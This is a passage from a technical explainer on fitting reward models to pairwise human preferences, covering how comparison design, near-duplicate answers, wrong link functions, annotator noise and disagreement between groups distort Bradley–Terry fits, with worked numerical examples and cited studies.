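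In an offline dataset, which the developer collected earlier or took from someone else, the opponents may come from quite different systems. If many of them resemble C, a response can earn a high score by beating poor answers that the trained system would never give. It also matters whether the two answers in a pair are drawn independently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider people who each follow the Bradley–Terry model but want different things. They divide the best average utility that any policy could achieve within a given distance of the reference policy by the average utility that RLHF achieves. When the draws are independent, the worst-case ratio grows at least exponentially with the inverse temperature of people's choices. When they are correlated, the ratio has no bound in terms of the inverse temperature. A developer can easily introduce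 correlation, for instance by pairing each answer with an edited version of itself. These worst-case results don't indicate how much utility RLHF loses on an ordinary dataset.

Active selection aims to save labelling effort by choosing the pairs expected to improve the reward model most. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer is chosen. This is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 for one that goes 90% one way, so a method that follows this rule selects mostly close pairs. In the three-answer example, the equal-weight fit predicts that A–B is the closest contest, with A chosen 45% of the time. If people compare A with B more than 1.75 times as often as each other pair, A overtakes B as the winning answer.

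Christiano and colleagues tried a form of active selection in 2017. They trained several reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions varied most. In some tasks, selecting clips this way made the results worse. They called the rule a crude approximation, so a wrong choice model is only one possible explanation.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, which changes the comparison distribution without anyone intending it. Suppose the three-answer dataset gains two paraphrases of B, and people again compare all pairs equally often. Three of the four answers compared with A are now versions of B, and A beats each of them 60% of the time. A's average chance of winning rises from 0.575 to 0.5875. B's falls from 0.65 to 0.575 because B is now also compared with its own paraphrases, which it beats only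 half the time. A therefore overtakes B and ranks first.

A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate can't affect the result. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this idea to learned rewards. They call a method robust if the change in learned scores from adding a response can be made arbitrarily small by making that response similar enough to an existing one, provided that the data reflect people's true choice probabilities. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with the usual penalty on squared scores, is not robust in this sense.

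Their remedy gives each response a weight and multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of its two responses. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. For example, if the space is a square and the data contain three of its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third corner lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.42 is split between the third corner and its copy. As long as people's rewards vary smoothly over the space, the weighted fit is robust in the required sense.

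Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the problem with a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the standard method gave the highest average reward to answers about romance. After near-duplicates were added, it gave the highest average to answers about art. The averages barely changed under the weighted method. They say the experiment demonstrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is, which would be hard to show with simulated annotators and one prompt.

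### Choosing the weights

The simplest remedy for an unwanted comparison distribution is to reweight the data. If a pair makes up 2% of the comparisons and a developer wants it to count for a third, each comparison of that pair counts about 17 times. With unlimited data, this gives exactly the same fit as the desired distribution. With 1,000 comparisons, however, only 20 answers are about that pair. If people choose one option in the pair 90% of the time, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 7 percentage points, compared with less than 2 if a third of the comparisons had been of that pair. Reweighting also can't supply data on a pair that nobody compared, so it could not repair any of the three reduced designs.

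In comparison data for language models, almost every answer appears only once, so the weights have to apply to groups of answers, and someone must decide which answers belong together. Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering similar answers before fitting, but leave open how to choose the clusters.

A second remedy is to always compare against a fixed reference distribution, such as the starting policy's answers. Throughout training, a higher score then means a better chance of beating a typical reference answer. The drawback is that the reference answers can become outdated. If C makes up a third of them, B stays ahead of A even after the trained system has stopped producing C.

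Collecting new pairs as the policy changes avoids this, and it helps even if the Bradley–Terry model is true. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, some agents in Pong learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them. The early clips had not covered the behaviour that the agents later developed. But new pairs also make the reward more specific to one policy. If a policy comes to produce A more than eight ninths of the time, a reward model fitted to its pairs ranks C above B, because A beats B by a wider margin than it beats C. That hardly matters for a system that nearly always answers A, but it would matter a great deal if someone reused the reward model to choose between a weaker system's answers.

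None of these remedies makes the choice model correct. Each amounts to choosing a comparison distribution, so a developer still needs a reason to prefer one. Procaccia and colleagues justify their weights as an approximation to a fit over all possible responses, counted evenly. Whether a count is even depends on how one measures distance between texts. They used numerical representations from a language model and took the space of responses to be a cube. Other shapes gave similar results in their case study, but a different representation could make different answers count as near-duplicates. They say that their weights are only one of several possible schemes.

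Shirali and colleagues instead argue that a single system for many people should maximise the average of their rewards. That average doesn't depend on which answers a developer sampled, so the learned ranking shouldn't either. On this view, no distribution of comparisons is right in itself, and the most we can ask is that the ranking learned from a distribution comes close to the ranking by average reward.

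The most practical justification for a choice of pairs is based on how the developer will use the reward. A Bradley–Terry fit keeps its errors smallest, on average, over the pairs that people compare, so it makes sense to ask about the pairs whose order will decide what the system does. If the system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, those are pairs of its own answers. This favours sampling from the current policy and collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. The argument shows where the errors should be small, but it doesn't resolve the voting theorists' dispute over whether an answer like A or one like B should come first.

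## What goes wrong when the link function is wrong?

In the three-answer example, no scores could reproduce people's choices, so there were no true scores to recover. In a milder case, each option has a true score and people's choices depend only on differences between scores, but the link function isn't logistic. We can then ask how far the fitted scores are from the true ones.

### Four link functions

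In a random utility model, the link function describes the noise in people's judgements. It is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two options' random disturbances (Kallus, 2025, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. The scale is a convention, so only the distribution's shape is a substantive assumption.

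To compare the shapes of four links, let one step be the score difference at which people choose the better option 75% of the time under each link. The table shows how often they choose it when the options are further apart. The normal link is Thurstone's. The Cauchy link represents heavy-tailed noise, in which very large disturbances are common. Under the random-answer link, people choose at random 20% of the time and otherwise follow the logistic link, so they choose the better option with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × σ(d) when the score difference is d.

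| Link | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Fitted difference for 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 75% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 4.0 |
| Normal | 75% | 91% | 98% | 99.7% | 5.1 |
| Cauchy | 75% | 85% | 90% | 92% | 2.2 |
| Random answers | 75% | 86% | 89% | 90% | 2.0 |

The last column shows the score difference a Bradley–Terry model fits to a four-step difference, divided by the one it fits to a single step, when people compare each pair directly and no other comparisons connect the options. The fitted score difference is then the log-odds of the choice, log[p / (1 − p)]. The log-odds grow in proportion to the true difference only under the logistic link. The normal link stretches large differences, while the Cauchy and random-answer links compress them. Under the random-answer link, the better option never wins more than 90% of the time, so its fitted lead in a direct comparison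 can't exceed log 9, or about 2.2.

These distortions can produce two kinds of error. In an error of scale, the fitted differences are too large or too small, but the options stay in the right order. Tuning β can correct this if all the differences are wrong by the same factor, as it does for an unknown inverse temperature, but no single β can compensate if large differences shrink more than small ones. In an error of order, a worse option scores higher than a better one.

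### When the order survives

The best Bradley–Terry fit puts the options in their true order if the true link F is strictly increasing and symmetric (F(d) + F(−d) = 1), every option has its own fitted score, and people compare all pairs equally often. F can otherwise have any shape. All four links in the table have both properties required of F. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) makes the same assumption about F for a method that does not require a known link.

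To see why, take two options y and z with true scores s(y) > s(z). For any third option v, s(y) − s(v) is larger than s(z) − s(v), so y is more likely than z to beat v, because F is strictly increasing. Also, y beats z with probability F(s(y) − s(z)), which is more than F(0), and F(0) is one half by symmetry. So y has the higher Borda score. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit ranks options by their Borda scores, so it puts y above z.

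For example, take four options: a baseline with a true score of 0, M with 1.8, B with 3.6 and A with 4. People answer at random 20% of the time and compare all six pairs equally often. The fitted scores are 0 for the baseline, 1.03 for M, 2.16 for B and 2.42 for A. The order is right, and M, B and A each get between 57% and 61% of their true scores. Roughly halving β would correct most of the error, even if the developer didn't know that some answers were random.

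### A reversal caused by random answers

Now suppose people compare only three of the six pairs: A with the baseline, M with the baseline, and B with M. This could happen if A is a complete rewrite of the baseline, M is an edit of the baseline, B is an edit of M, and people compare each version with the one it was made from.

People choose A over the baseline with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × σ(4), or 88.6%, so A's fitted score is log(0.886 / 0.114), about 2.05. They choose M over the baseline with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × σ(1.8), or 78.7%, and B over M equally often. Each of these two comparisons has log-odds of about 1.304, and B's fitted score is their sum, about 2.61. The fit therefore ranks B above A and predicts that people would choose B over A 64% of the time, when they would actually do so 42% of the time.

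The coin tosses shrink one large lead more than two small ones. They cut A's lead over the baseline from 4 to 2.05, but each of B's two steps only from 1.8 to 1.30. With these pairs, any B that reaches a true score above about 2.7 in two equal steps is scored above A. Making A better hardly helps, because its score cannot exceed 2.2, which is still below B's 2.61.

The three comparisons form no loop, so the developer could not detect the mistake from the data, just as in the reduced three-answer designs. But it is easy to prevent if the developer can collect other pairs. Once people compare A with B directly about a third as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first.

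A developer can instead fit a link that allows for random answers. Fitting the exact rule, 0.1 + 0.8 × σ(d), recovers the true scores of 4 for A and 3.6 for B, but the developer would have to know how often people answer at random. If the developer assumed a rate of 10%, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, the fitted scores would be 2.56 for A and 3.01 for B, still in the wrong order. In this example, the assumed rate has to be at least about 18% for the order to be right.

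With normal noise, the error is in the opposite direction and much smaller. Suppose A's true score is 2 on the scale of Thurstone's model, so that it beats the baseline 97.7% of the time, and B's lead over the baseline is again made up of two equal steps. The logistic fit exaggerates A's single large lead, so it ranks A first until B's true score passes 2.23. The fit therefore gets the order wrong only when the two scores are within about 11% of each other. In the random-answer example, it would reverse the order even if A's true score were 48% higher than B's. Developers have more reason to worry about how often people answer at random than about whether their noise is logistic or normal.

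So far, we have assumed that raters who slip choose at random. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who attend only partly to the options and otherwise fall back on a default, such as a preference for concise answers or familiar formats. A Bradley–Terry model can represent such a default, which then becomes part of the learned reward. Suppose that people default to the shorter answer 20% of the time. If B is shorter than A, people now choose A over B only 48% of the time, because 0.8 × σ(0.4) is 0.48. Comparing A with B directly no longer helps, because the majority choice is wrong whenever the worse answer is shorter and the true scores differ by less than 0.51. The proof of order preservation does not cover this case, because choices no longer depend only on the difference between true scores.

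### Rewards that are weighted sums of features

The proof also assumed that every option had its own score, which reward models don't provide. The simplest alternative is a weighted sum of features, r(y) = u · φ(y), where φ(y) lists the features of answer y and u lists their weights. The score difference between two answers is then u · x, where x is the difference between their features. If the true reward has this form and only the link is wrong, the question is whether the fit finds the right weights, or at least the right proportions between them, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor doesn't change any ranking.

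Econometricians and statisticians studied this problem long before anyone trained reward models. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation Despite Misspecifications*, gave conditions under which fitting a model with the wrong noise distribution still recovers the true weights up to a common factor. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, quotes Ruud's admission that the result depends on an assumption "too restrictive to be generally applicable".

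Li and Duan proved a more general version of Ruud's result six years later in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, allowing the true link to be arbitrary. Their result requires the loss to be a convex function of the score difference, as the logistic loss is, and the average loss to have a proper minimum. It also requires the features to be distributed so that, for any other list of weights b, the average of b · x among pairs with the same true score difference u · x is a linear function of that difference.

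The third condition holds whenever the feature differences are elliptically symmetric, meaning their density is constant along ellipses (ellipsoids, with more than two features) around a common centre. The multivariate normal distribution is the standard example. If we take only the points with a given value of u · x, their centre moves along a straight line as that value changes.

Park and Weisberg (1995), in *Fisher Consistency of GEE Models Under Link Misspecification*, give a short proof. Take any candidate weights b, and look at all the pairs that share one value of u · x. People's answers depend on the features only through u · x, so within this group any variation in b · x is useless for predicting them. Since the loss is convex, replacing b · x by its average within the group cannot increase the average loss. By the third condition, that average is c times u · x for some number c.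 (No constant term is needed, because it is arbitrary which answer in a pair comes first and the differences average zero.) Therefore

E[loss at b · x] ≥ E[loss at c · (u · x)]

If the features are elliptical, then for any weights a developer tries, some multiple of the true weights fits the comparisons at least as well. The best multiple is positive as long as people choose the better option more than half the time. Even 20% random answers would only shrink all the learned weights by the same factor.

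How much the scale changes depends on the noise. Cramer simulated choices with two normally distributed features, each with a true weight of 1, and fitted a logistic model to 3,000 observations, repeating this 100 times. The features and the noise all had the same variance. The first weight averaged 1.00 with logistic noise, 0.96 with normal noise and 1.03 with moderately heavy-tailed noise. Even when the noise took only two values, which makes the link a step function, the weight averaged 0.84. The feature's average effect on the choice probability varied less, staying between 0.121 and 0.130 in all four cases. Because the two features played identical roles, their weights would stay about equal under any of these noise distributions, so the simulation tests how much the scale changes but not whether the ratio of the weights does.

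### Why features of responses may not qualify

If a developer draws both answers in a pair from the same source, the differences between their features are symmetric around zero, but elliptical symmetry is a much stronger condition. Many properties that matter in an answer, such as whether it is correct or contains a refusal, are either present or absent, so their differences can only be −1, 0 or 1. Others, such as length, often have a few extreme values. The theorem also assumes fixed features, whereas a neural network learns its features during training. Free scores are non-elliptical too, because each option has a feature that equals 1 for that option and 0 for all others, so the theorem does not apply to A and B.

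Two yes-or-no features are enough to distort the weights. Suppose that being correct adds 8 to an answer's true score, and each worked example adds 1. In the training data, half of the answers are correct and, independently, half contain one worked example and half contain none. The developer pairs answers at random, and people again toss a coin 20% of the time. The best fit gives correctness a weight of 2.26 and a worked example a weight of 0.56, so correctness counts only about four times as much as an example instead of eight. When only one answer is correct, people choose it almost 90% of the time, which is the most the coin tosses allow, so an advantage of 8 produces almost the same choices as an advantage of 5.

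Among the training answers, this error affects only the scale of the scores and does no harm, because a correct answer still outscores an incorrect one in every case. But if a system trained on this reward learns to add more examples than the training answers have, the fitted scores can rank its answers in the wrong order. An incorrect answer with five worked examples has a fitted score of 2.8, against 2.3 for a correct answer with none, although their true scores are 5 and 8.

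Park and Weisberg ran a simulation in which the third condition failed. With skewed, exponentially distributed features and true weights of 1 and −1, the fitted weights pointed 26 degrees away from the true direction on average. When the weights were 1 and 1, the condition held and the fit did about as well as with normal features. The size of the error is weak evidence about reward models, because the simulation fitted a straight line to a quadratic link. Using comparisons would also have removed this error. The difference between two draws of an exponential feature is symmetric, so weights of 1 and −1 are no harder to recover than 1 and 1. Weights of different sizes, like those for correctness and worked examples, can still make the fitted direction wrong.

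Park and Weisberg expect the condition to hold at least approximately in many problems. This is plausible for rewards that combine many minor features, since sums of many small independent contributions tend towards a normal distribution. It is least plausible where one or two properties, such as correctness or safety, dominate people's choices.

Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, shows that a misspecified logistic fit usually gets the sizes of the weights wrong but still gets their signs right under conditions that are easy to satisfy. In one of his calculations, where the problem was noise that varied between people rather than a wrong link, true weights of −2 and 1 became −0.86 and 0.63. The fit still treats the first feature as bad and the second as good, but it gives the first about 1.4 times as much weight as the second instead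 of twice as much. Even with the correct signs, it can therefore misrank two answers when one is better on the first feature and the other is better on the second.

### Near-certain preferences

The links in the table differ most when one option almost always wins, and the fitted scores are also most fragile there. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how a prediction about one pair depends on the choice rates for others. Suppose people compare option i with k and option k with j, but never i with j. If the fitted model has link F, its prediction for the missing pair is

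p(i over j) = F(F⁻¹(p(i over k)) + F⁻¹(p(k over j)))

The model turns the two known probabilities into score differences, adds them, and turns the sum back into a probability. For the Bradley–Terry model, this means multiplying the odds.

In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, p(k over j) is 0.02, so j nearly always beats k. If p(i over k) is 0.9999, the odds of i over j are 9,999 × (0.02 / 0.98), or about 204 to 1, which gives a predicted probability of about 0.995 (the paper prints 0.96). If p(i over k) is 0.9801 instead, the prediction is about 0.50. Lowering p(i over k) by about two percentage points therefore lowers the predicted p(i over j) by almost fifty.

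Comparisons with k are a poor way to judge i and j, because both beat k almost every time. The model's estimates of i and j therefore depend entirely on how rarely they lose. Loss rates of 0.01% and 2% are very different as odds but hard to tell apart in a small sample. An option with a 2% loss rate has about a 13% chance of winning 100 comparisons in a row.

This fragility can exist even when the link is right, and a slightly wrong link is enough to trigger it. Suppose choices follow the logistic link with p(i over k) at 0.9999 and p(k over j) at 0.02, except that people choose by coin toss 4% of the time. The observed rates become about 0.980 and 0.039, and the Bradley–Terry fit predicts that i beats j 67% of the time, whereas people would actually choose i about 98% of the time. The random choices erase most of i's predicted lead, though the same 4% would hardly matter in an even contest.

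Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the problem arises with any smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric link function that runs from 0 to 1, including the logistic. As preferences approach certainty, one predicted probability can become arbitrarily sensitive to changes in another. Replacing the logistic function with the normal CDF therefore doesn't remove the problem.

How often this matters depends on the data. Xu and Kankanhalli derive a formula for the share of combinations of p(i over k) and p(k over j) at which p(i over j) is sensitive to small changes in them. If every combination were equally common, p(i over j) would change more than twice as fast as p(i over k) in about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in only 0.3%. But in practice some combinations are more common than others. A developer who pairs good answers with obviously bad ones to get clear-cut labels collects the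 near-certain preferences that cause this sensitivity.

To test whether trained systems behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, and no example compared the first with the third. The rate at which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. The researchers then asked each trained model for its preferences 200 times. The learned probabilities jumped from near 0 to near 1 over comparatively small changes in the data. However, some large jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, which they tentatively attribute to biases in the model and difficulties in optimisation. The experiment shows that a DPO-trained model can be very sensitive to its data, but it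 is weaker evidence that near-certain preferences cause this sensitivity.

According to Xu and Kankanhalli, developers must either accept this sensitivity or weaken the strongest preferences in the model. The usual penalty on squared scores weakens them by stopping any lead from growing very large, but it also understates leads that are real. They also suggest asking people to rank three or more options at a time, because the probability of a whole ranking is less sensitive in the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. But that extension still implies the Bradley–Terry formula for each pair, so a prediction about i and j remains as sensitive as before to the pairs that connect them.

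Comparing options directly is a more reliable remedy. If i and j each beat k 98% of the time, one comparison between i and j gives as much information about their score difference as about 50 comparisons with k, even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. Direct comparisons also rank i and j correctly when the link is wrong but still increasing and symmetric, because the option with the higher true score wins most of them.

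## What if people differ, or are noisier on some comparisons than on others?

A link function assigns the same choice probability to a given score difference for every annotator and comparison, but real annotators vary more than this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some of their answers express stable preferences while others reflect no underlying preference, depending on the task, the content and the annotator. An inverse temperature λ can be absorbed into the scale of the reward only if it is the same for every annotator and comparison.

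### Noise that varies with the annotator

Suppose all annotators share one reward but have different values of λ, and the developer assigns comparisons to them at random. The pooled probability of choosing an answer whose reward is d higher than the other's is the average of σ(λd) over annotators. This average is an increasing, symmetric function of d, so pooling is another case of a wrong link function. If every option has its own score and people compare all pairs equally often, the fit still ranks the options correctly.

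The sizes of the differences do change. If half the annotators have a λ of 2 and half a λ of 0.2, together they choose the better of two answers 72% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 84% of the time when its reward is higher by 4. Fitting the reward difference directly to each pair's percentage gives 0.92 and 1.69, so the fitted difference less than doubles when the true difference quadruples.

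A developer who records which annotator gave each answer can estimate a separate λ for each annotator. This works because when two annotators share a reward, their log-odds differ by the same factor on every pair. Liu and colleagues describe models that predict λ from an annotator's characteristics, such as demographics.

### Noise that varies with the pair

Noise that depends on the options can reverse the ranking. Suppose people compare three answers, and the true scores are 0 for a poor answer, 2 for a short one and 3 for a technical one. The technical answer is hard to judge, so every comparison that includes it has a λ of 0.25.

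| Comparison | True lead | λ | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short over poor | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| Technical over poor | 3 | 0.25 | 68% |
| Technical over short | 1 | 0.25 | 56% |

If people compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are 0 for the poor answer, 1.32 for the short one and 1.21 for the technical one. The technical answer is the best and beats both others, but it comes second because its wins are narrow. Multiplying the scores by a constant can't correct the ranking. A developer who knew λ for each pair could put it into the formula and recover the true scores.

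Noise can also vary between prompts but stay constant within each one. The answers to each prompt are then still ranked correctly, but training has a stronger effect on some prompts than on others. With β equal to 1, a true reward difference of 2 multiplies the better answer's relative probability by 7.4 where λ is 1, but by only 1.6 where λ is 0.25. The system therefore learns least from the prompts that annotators find hardest to judge, even if those prompts matter most.

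### Estimating the noise in each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to set λ for each comparison. The language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the response the annotator chose reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on an early piece of information. The inverse temperature is then

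λ = σ(k · (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which λ falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. In their main experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so λ is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5. The reward model trains on the usual logistic loss with each score difference multiplied by its λ, so it hardly reacts to answers that the judge suspects.

The main experiment used CogBias, a set of about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues turned each case into a choice between its least biased and most biased options. They simulated annotators by marking the biased option as preferred in three labels out of four. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, with the resulting reward and tested it on 2,900 held-out prompts. It gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. With λ fixed, the same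 procedure produced a model that did so only about 1.7% of the time. When five labels out of six favored the biased option, the model trained without fixing λ still gave the unbiased answer 53.5% of the time.

A fixed λ fails because its value affects only the size of the gap between the two answers' scores, not which score is higher. If three labels in four favour the biased answer, the best fit scores that answer higher for any positive λ. An additional experiment on a smaller dataset supports this explanation. The judge rated only whether the question invited bias, so λ didn't depend on which answer the annotator had chosen. Accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as the 9.9% with a fixed λ.

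The full method succeeds because λ depends on the chosen answer. One correct label outweighs three biased ones if its λ is more than three times as large, in which case the judge in effect overrules most of the annotators. This dependence also means that the probabilities the method gives to the two possible answers generally don't add up to 1, so it is more a way of weighting data than a model of noisy choice.

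The results therefore depend heavily on the judge. On the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved on the fixed-λ version by over 80 percentage points. On the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one point. The researchers also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the cases where the judge was systematically wrong. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's answers only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. However, CogBias supplies a least biased option for every case, whereas with real annotators the judge would also have to distinguish a biased answer from an unusual but sincere preference.

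### When people want different things

Suppose 70% of people value answer X one unit above answer Y, and 30% value Y five units above X. Everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with a λ of 1. People in the larger group choose X with probability σ(1), or 73.1%, and people in the smaller group with probability σ(−5), or 0.7%. The pooled probability is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.514

X therefore wins 51.4% of the time, and its fitted reward is 0.055 higher than Y's. But average utility favours Y by 0.8 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8). The logistic curve flattens as the difference in utility grows, so a preference of five units moves a person's choice probability only about twice as far from one half as a preference of one unit.

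Surprisingly, noisier answers would help. If everyone's λ were 0.5, Y would win 54% of the time, but if it were 2, X would win 62% of the time. When λ is low, the curve is nearly straight over the range of leads, so pooled choices follow average utility. When λ is high, each person nearly always picks their favourite, so the result approaches a simple vote. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses in which changing only the noise level reverses DPO's ranking of two of them.

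Even if each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, their pooled choices may not. Suppose half of a population gives A, B and C scores of 6, 3 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1 and 2. Overall, A beats B 61% of the time and B beats C 61% of the time, but A beats C only 56% of the time. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, A would beat C 71% of the time, and under any model where the chance of winning strictly increases with the difference in scores, it would do so more than 61% of the time.

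Pooled answers can also favour a compromise that only a minority prefer. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users assign long, medium and short summaries utilities of 4, 1 and 0. Another third assign 0, 1 and 4, and the rest, who mildly prefer medium summaries, assign 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries beat each of them 50.3% of the time.

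Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, call this failure annotator misspecification. They simulated two annotators, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot coffee, comparing coffees at random temperatures. A model fitted as if there were a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked.

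Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in a language model trained on two simulated annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. The trained model often wrote medium-length sentences. When all the preferences came from a single simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, the model learned to write both kinds. A single reward could therefore represent a taste for both extremes, so the failure came from pooling the two annotators. They separated the two annotators without identity labels in the coffee experiment, but the same approach failed with language.

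### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement as one case of hidden context, which is any information that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include an annotator's identity and, if the developer merges datasets with different instructions, the instructions the annotator received. Their main example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on their choices removes information that is a small nuisance to the majority and extremely valuable to everyone else.

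Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fit still ranks options by average utility if hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to every option. The Pell Grant example violates this assumption because opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about ordinary advice.

In general, you can't determine average utility from anonymous comparisons. We would see the same 51.4% as in the 70/30 example if everyone valued X 0.055 above Y, but X would then have the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this result for people who always choose their favourite, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous choice model.

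A developer can still try to detect the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which output a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(y beats y′) = Φ([μ(y) − μ(y′)] / √[s(y)² + s(y′)²])

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The model had detected the conflict without knowing which instructions lay behind each label.

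A wide spread can also be a sign that a response is harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a system into giving harmful answers. A second version, which gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, preferred it on 32%. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced this to 13%, with 66% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This cautious scoring works well here because people often disagree about a response when it is harmful. In the Pell Grant example, the same rule would penalise a response for being much more useful to some people than to others.

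A distributional model doesn't solve the 70/30 problem either. If the normal version matches the 51.4% win rate, it must give X the higher mean. Its standard deviations are also hard to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, that number could differ between prompts, so a larger standard deviation on one prompt than on another doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement.

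Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether it exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the standards are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a response above the low standard and 16% put it above the high one, its mean score is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is about 2. The method improved results on four datasets where annotators disagreed. However, the extra labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the improvement may partly reflect information already in those models.

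### What identities and repeated answers make possible

Asking each person only once has an unavoidable cost. Gölz and colleagues show that if utilities range from 0 to 1, everyone has the same λ and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee an average utility closer to the best achievable than a factor of

(λ / 2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

This is 1.08 when λ is 1 and 5.0 when λ is 10. The proof uses a small minority who care intensely about one option and a majority who mildly prefer all the others, in proportions that make every comparison split evenly. It is then impossible to tell from the choices which option the minority wants.

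Asking the same person twice helps distinguish differing preferences from a weak preference that everyone shares. In the 70/30 population, someone asked twice about X and Y would choose X both times with probability 37%. If everyone had the same small preference for X, the probability would be 26%. The test assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's preferences. People who remember and repeat their first answer would appear to have strong preferences that conflict with other people's.

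Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same annotator, possibly on different prompts, to estimate how much reward differences vary between people. They add a correction for this variation to DPO's loss. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the policy away from a compromise and towards the responses with the highest average reward. However, the correction relies on an approximation that works best when disagreement is mild. In the 70/30 example, the corrected equation has three solutions for X's lead, at about 0.10, 1.9 and −2.0, none of which is the true value of −0.8.

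Shirali and colleagues show that a developer with labels from every type of user can recover the average reward exactly by keeping only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose a panel of ten people from the 70/30 population has seven from the larger group and three from the smaller. The log-odds that a unanimous panel prefers Y are 3 × 5 − 7 × 1, or 8, and dividing by ten gives Y's true average lead of 0.8. However, only about one such panel in 10,000 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

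They also tried the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types who cared only about length. Agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. To build the training data, they resampled the simulated answers until all three types agreed, so these figures don't reflect how many answers were discarded. A developer who knows each annotator's type can avoid discarding answers by fitting one reward model per type and averaging their scores, but must then train and store several models.

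### Comparing intensities between people

All of these remedies aim at average utility, and economists have long objected that nobody can observe whether one person's preference is stronger than another's. In the Bradley–Terry model with λ set to 1, a unit of utility is the lead at which a person chooses the better answer 73% of the time. So saying that the smaller group prefers Y by five units means only that its members choose Y 99.3% of the time. They may care five times as much as the larger group, or they may care equally and choose more consistently, with a λ of 5 and a lead of 1. In the second case, average utility favours X by 0.4. No number of repeated answers can distinguish the two cases, even if the developer knows who gave each one.

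Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone has the same λ. This gives the comparison a definite meaning, but it is a strong assumption if annotators differ in care and expertise. It also gives extra weight to someone who chooses Y every time, whatever their real feelings, because they appear to have an unlimited preference for Y unless the method caps individual utilities.

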